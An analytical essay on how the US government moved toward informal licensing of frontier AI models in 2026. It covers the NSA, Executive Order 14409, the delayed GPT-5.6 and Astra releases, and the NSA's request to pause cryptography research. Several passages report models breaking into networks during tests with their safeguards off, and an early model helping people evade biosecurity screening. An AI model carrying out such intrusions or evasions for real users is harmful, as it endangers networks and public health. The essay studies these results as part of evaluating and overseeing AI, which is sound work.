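A capability jump can reduce uncertainty about a danger before anyone gets hurt. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model can break into a well-defended network by itself. Government hackers build a test network. A model with this ability would get in 80 percent of the time, and a model without it 2 percent of the time. If the new model gets in, the official should raise the estimate to

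(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 0.82.

A single test has raised the estimate from 10 percent to 82 percent, a change that a divided panel of experts could hardly have produced.

But the test gives little evidence about whether anyone will use the model to do harm. If the official believes that a model with this ability has a 50 percent chance of causing a serious attack within a year of its release, the test result raises the estimated risk of an attack from 5 percent to 41 percent. The 50 percent is still a guess, so two officials can accept the same test result and disagree about control, for instance because only one trusts the developer's safeguards.

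Demonstrations also give clearer evidence about hacking than about some other dangers. Researchers can have a model attack a working copy of a company's network, but they can't directly test whether it could help someone start a pandemic. Biologists have to rely on substitutes such as exam questions and simulated requests, which leave more room for doubt.

### Who hears first

People who warn about AI usually address voters or Congress, but news of a jump in hacking ability tends to reach security agencies first. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* on private talks that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. The public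 heard about it in December.

The NSA has specialists who can check such a claim, and it can make requests of companies without a new law. It also has its own reasons to act, because it helps protect military and intelligence networks that an attacker could use these models to break into, and it would like to use the models itself. None of this depends on whether voters care about AI, so the low-salience explanation applies much less to security agencies than to Congress.

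In October Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new task force to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice. The task force's members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office, so it isn't purely a security body.

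When officials hear about a jump in AI capability before the public does, they can act months sooner. The drawback is that they also decide by themselves how serious the danger is and what to do about it.

### Control for advantage

A government can use the same AI capabilities that it would fear in an enemy's hands. A capability jump therefore raises the value of being ahead, and a government may want control mainly to get that advantage.

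Plenty of evidence for this motive comes from the United States. When Trump called off the first signing of his order in May, he said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). Three days after he signed the final version, he issued a memorandum telling security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to agency staff. The Congressional Research Service also sees a shift in federal policy since Biden from AI safety, meaning giving models acceptable values, to AI security, meaning protecting systems from attack.

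A government mainly interested in safety would probably test for every kind of catastrophe and restrict a dangerous model for Americans as well as foreigners. One mainly interested in advantage would test for abilities useful in espionage and war, get early access for itself, and keep foreigners out. The American record in 2026 is mixed. The tests used to decide which models need review cover only hacking, so a model could escape review even if it were very good at helping someone design a virus. The June 2026 directive applied only to foreign nationals. But officials also delayed a model that American companies wanted to buy, and Trump's order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, which does little for American power abroad.

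A state that takes control of a technology to gain an advantage can leave its dangers in place or add new ones. The Atomic Energy Commission's secret release of radioactive material at Hanford, for example, served a military purpose. A security agency that controlled AI might likewise keep a model from the public while pressing its developer to build a stronger one.

### Executive Order 14409

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of the order that Trump signed on 2 June, a weaker version of the draft he had rejected in May. It gave officials 60 days to set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Within the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

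1. ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
3. work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, and public release could come considerably later. Many summaries, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), describe the 30 days as the period before public release.

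Trump's order states that its section on advanced models does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, which the Center for American Progress calls "a stark contradiction" of the order. The restriction did contradict the order's policy, but it was legally compatible with the order, because the disclaimer only prevents officials from using this order as the basis for a license requirement. Another clause leaves every agency's existing powers intact, and the Commerce Department relied on export-control law. The order also gives nobody a right to sue under it, so a developer with a complaint about the order's review would need another legal basis.

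The order is not binding, so on its own it ranks below the lowest rung of the ladder of control, which is a binding duty to disclose. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, criticized it for leaving companies free to release powerful models. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part.

Lawyers took the order seriously even though its terms were voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it "voluntary in form" but pointed to the significant institutions it created, including the classified tests. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

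### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to make its GPT-5.6 model widely available on 26 June. Instead it gave the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) repeats a report that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". A few hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Axios reported on 8 July that OpenAI had permission for a broad launch.

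The voluntary framework was not due until 1 August, so OpenAI was waiting for approval under a procedure that did not yet exist. The Center for American Progress argues that the restrictions on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. This is plausible, since those restrictions were still in force on 26 June. But OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, as it had already agreed to government testing and wanted federal agencies as customers.

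Thirteen days after the reported approval, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of the model that officials had just cleared. Their review may still have been competent. They had to judge whether OpenAI could safely sell the model with its safeguards on, but the attack came from an internal test with some of the safeguards off, which no review of public releases would catch. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 became available for government work on 4 August.

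### The August framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details, and the White House has kept the text secret. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests American models.

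Outsiders cannot confidently place the framework on the ladder without its text. It probably imposes no legal duty to wait for approval, since it rests on an order that disclaims licensing, but a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic may wait anyway.

### The Astra models

OpenAI's next models were more capable, but much less is publicly known about how the US government reviewed them. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra in August because the model had triggered the company's safety protocols, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026). The company began a phased release on 3 September, according to *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026).

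GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for hacking, the highest level on its scale. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that some organizations received it first. OpenAI restricted the released version to defensive work and planned to release stronger functions in stages through a program for network defenders. By 8 September the model was reaching ordinary ChatGPT users, according to WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026). Giving selected organizations access first resembles the procedure in Trump's order, but a cautious company might have done the same without being asked.

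At the end of September, OpenAI pulled another release over security worries, which was likely to delay GPT-6.1 (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). VandeHei reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" but does not name them, so outsiders can't tell whether officials caused either this delay or the one in August.

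The best-documented outside review of GPT-6.2 Astra came from a private organization, SecureBio, which received access on 26 October to test for biological dangers (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early version of the model, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although versions with all their safeguards on refused throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio had no power to stop the release, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model became public.

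### What the British tests found

On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes tests on a simulated company network that security specialists had reviewed and that had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 11 before an unrelated technical problem stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

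These results do not mean that any ChatGPT user can break into a bank, because the institute tested the models with their hacking safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Even so, progress had been very fast. No model had beaten the institute's earlier network, which was small and poorly defended, until April, when Mythos Preview did.

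The results also make the American reviews look odd. In June officials delayed GPT-5.6, whose best version later failed every attempt on the British network. GPT-6 Astra, which almost never failed, was rolling out to ChatGPT users within five days of its first release. No public evidence settles why. Officials may have studied it during the August pause and decided that OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, or they may have become less strict or had little involvement.

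### The cryptography request

On 2 December the NSA advised organizations to switch immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) explained part of the reason. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the older encryption that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

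The companies did not mention a pause in their research. But *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report published by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. Google's nearly stopped in November. VandeHei confirms the request but is unsure whether every company complied.

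The NSA is considering stronger measures. It may require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and it may ask to see any important code-breaking result first. It also wants to limit customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses. Nobody has said publicly whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

Both motives, protecting Americans and staying ahead, are visible here. The NSA breaks codes, so learning of every new weakness before anyone else would greatly help its spying. But it also told everyone to change their encryption, and an agency that cared only about spying would have kept quiet. Officials also feared that China might steal the companies' work, which is a reason for secrecy under either motive.

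The companies seem divided about the policy. In their joint statement, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries. The next day, Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do the research anyway.

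Soghoian is probably right about the long run. In the 1990s the American government tried to control the export and use of strong encryption and failed. A delay could still help if people used it to replace weak encryption, but the available time looks too short. One source said that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones and that Anthropic had already lost nearly two months to the pause. OpenAI and Anthropic do not expect to finish replacing their own encryption until the first half of 2027, and most organizations will be slower.

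### Is "de facto licensing" accurate?

The table places each step on the ladder of control.

| Step in 2026 | Did it bind companies? | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview, April | No; the company's own decision | None |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | No; it binds only agencies | None, though it resembles a disclosure duty |
| June 2026 directive, 12–30 June | Yes | Licensing on paper, a halt in practice |
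| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June to 8 July | No known legal order | None, but it worked like licensing |
| August framework | Officially not; the text is secret | Probably none, but it may work like licensing |
| Pause in cryptography research, autumn | Apparently not; reported as a request | None, but it worked like a halt |
| Clearances and first look, under consideration in December | Undecided | Licensing, if binding |

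The release of GPT-5.6 is a clear case of de facto licensing. OpenAI wanted to launch the model, the government asked it to hold back, and the company waited until officials agreed. If VandeHei is right that the administration has rejected models, the evidence for licensing is stronger, because rejections would show that officials have real control over releases.

"De facto licensing" is accurate for the largest American developers' best hacking models since late June, but it exaggerates how far the practice extends across frontier AI in general. The Center for American Progress calls the review voluntary "in name only", but no company is known to have refused it, so nobody knows what the penalty would be. The threshold depends on hacking ability alone. The government's part in the Astra releases is unknown, and officials mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions.

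It also makes the practice sound more orderly than it is. AI developers outside the government's circle don't even know what standard they must meet, whereas an aircraft manufacturer knows which tests a new aircraft must pass and can challenge a refusal.

### Did the state act before a crisis?

Officials acted in June, before there was a crisis as defined here. They mainly wanted to prevent serious cyberattacks with highly capable models, and Mythos and Fable had caused no known disaster. Attackers had already done some harm with less capable models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. But few people outside the computer security industry treated this as a crisis.

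Only the June 2026 directive counts as state control before a crisis, because it was binding, and it lasted 18 days. The other measures were requests that companies chose to follow, perhaps because they feared something worse.

The capability jump is a partial exception to the usual pattern, in which states rarely take control before a crisis. Mythos convinced a small number of officials that the danger was real and gave them a reason to care about it, but it did not lead to a law. Companies went along with what officials asked, so officials could move quickly and had less need to persuade Congress to legislate. An informal arrangement that works tolerably well may even delay a law by making it look unnecessary.

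### Two forecasts from 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to improve so fast that the US government would stop treating it as an ordinary industry. He expected some form of government project to build superintelligence, comparable to the Manhattan Project, by 2027 or 2028. The government would not necessarily have to formally nationalize the leading companies, and could work through contracts with them.

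Later that year Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis proposed a different model, "soft nationalization". They expected the government to gain control in steps as new national security concerns arose, by combining many policies such as inspections, limits on customers and restrictions on publishing research. They considered full nationalization possible but unlikely, partly because the leading companies were worth trillions of dollars and had built their businesses around AI.

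Cheng and Katzke have been closer to right so far. OpenAI and Anthropic are still private companies, and the government's influence has grown step by step. Approving GPT-5.6 customers one by one is very similar to one of the measures they listed, and the request to stop research on a sensitive subject resembles another.

Cheng and Katzke were less successful in predicting what the government would be willing to slow down. They expected it not to hold back American research unless China and other rivals joined an agreement, except possibly for risky work that brought little advantage. Code-breaking brings an enormous advantage, yet the NSA reportedly asked three American companies to pause their research without such an agreement. Cheng and Katzke could reply that the NSA may be continuing the work itself, in which case the country has not given up the advantage. They also wrote mostly about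 requirements and formal limits, while officials have relied heavily on requests.

Soft nationalization is also a fairly easy forecast to get right. Cheng and Katzke listed 13 groups of policies, from ordinary regulation to government ownership, so almost any increase in government involvement would fit. Only a sudden takeover, or years of leaving the companies alone, would clearly contradict the forecast.

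Aschenbrenner made a riskier prediction and got some important things right. A jump in capability, rather than a catastrophe, drew in the security agencies. Officials worry about Chinese theft, and the clearances the NSA is considering are the sort of precaution *Situational Awareness* recommended for AI laboratories. But the government has not merged the companies' research or put itself in charge of building superintelligence. It acts as a gatekeeper and a customer, and Trump has repeatedly said he wants companies to keep moving fast.

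It is too early to call Aschenbrenner's main prediction wrong, because 2027 has not begun. Cheng and Katzke doubt a takeover for reasons such as the size of the companies and the legal difficulties, but these would matter less to a badly frightened government. In June officials stretched export law to respond to a flaw in one company's safeguards. They might go further and find the money to buy OpenAI if a model could break most of the world's encryption.
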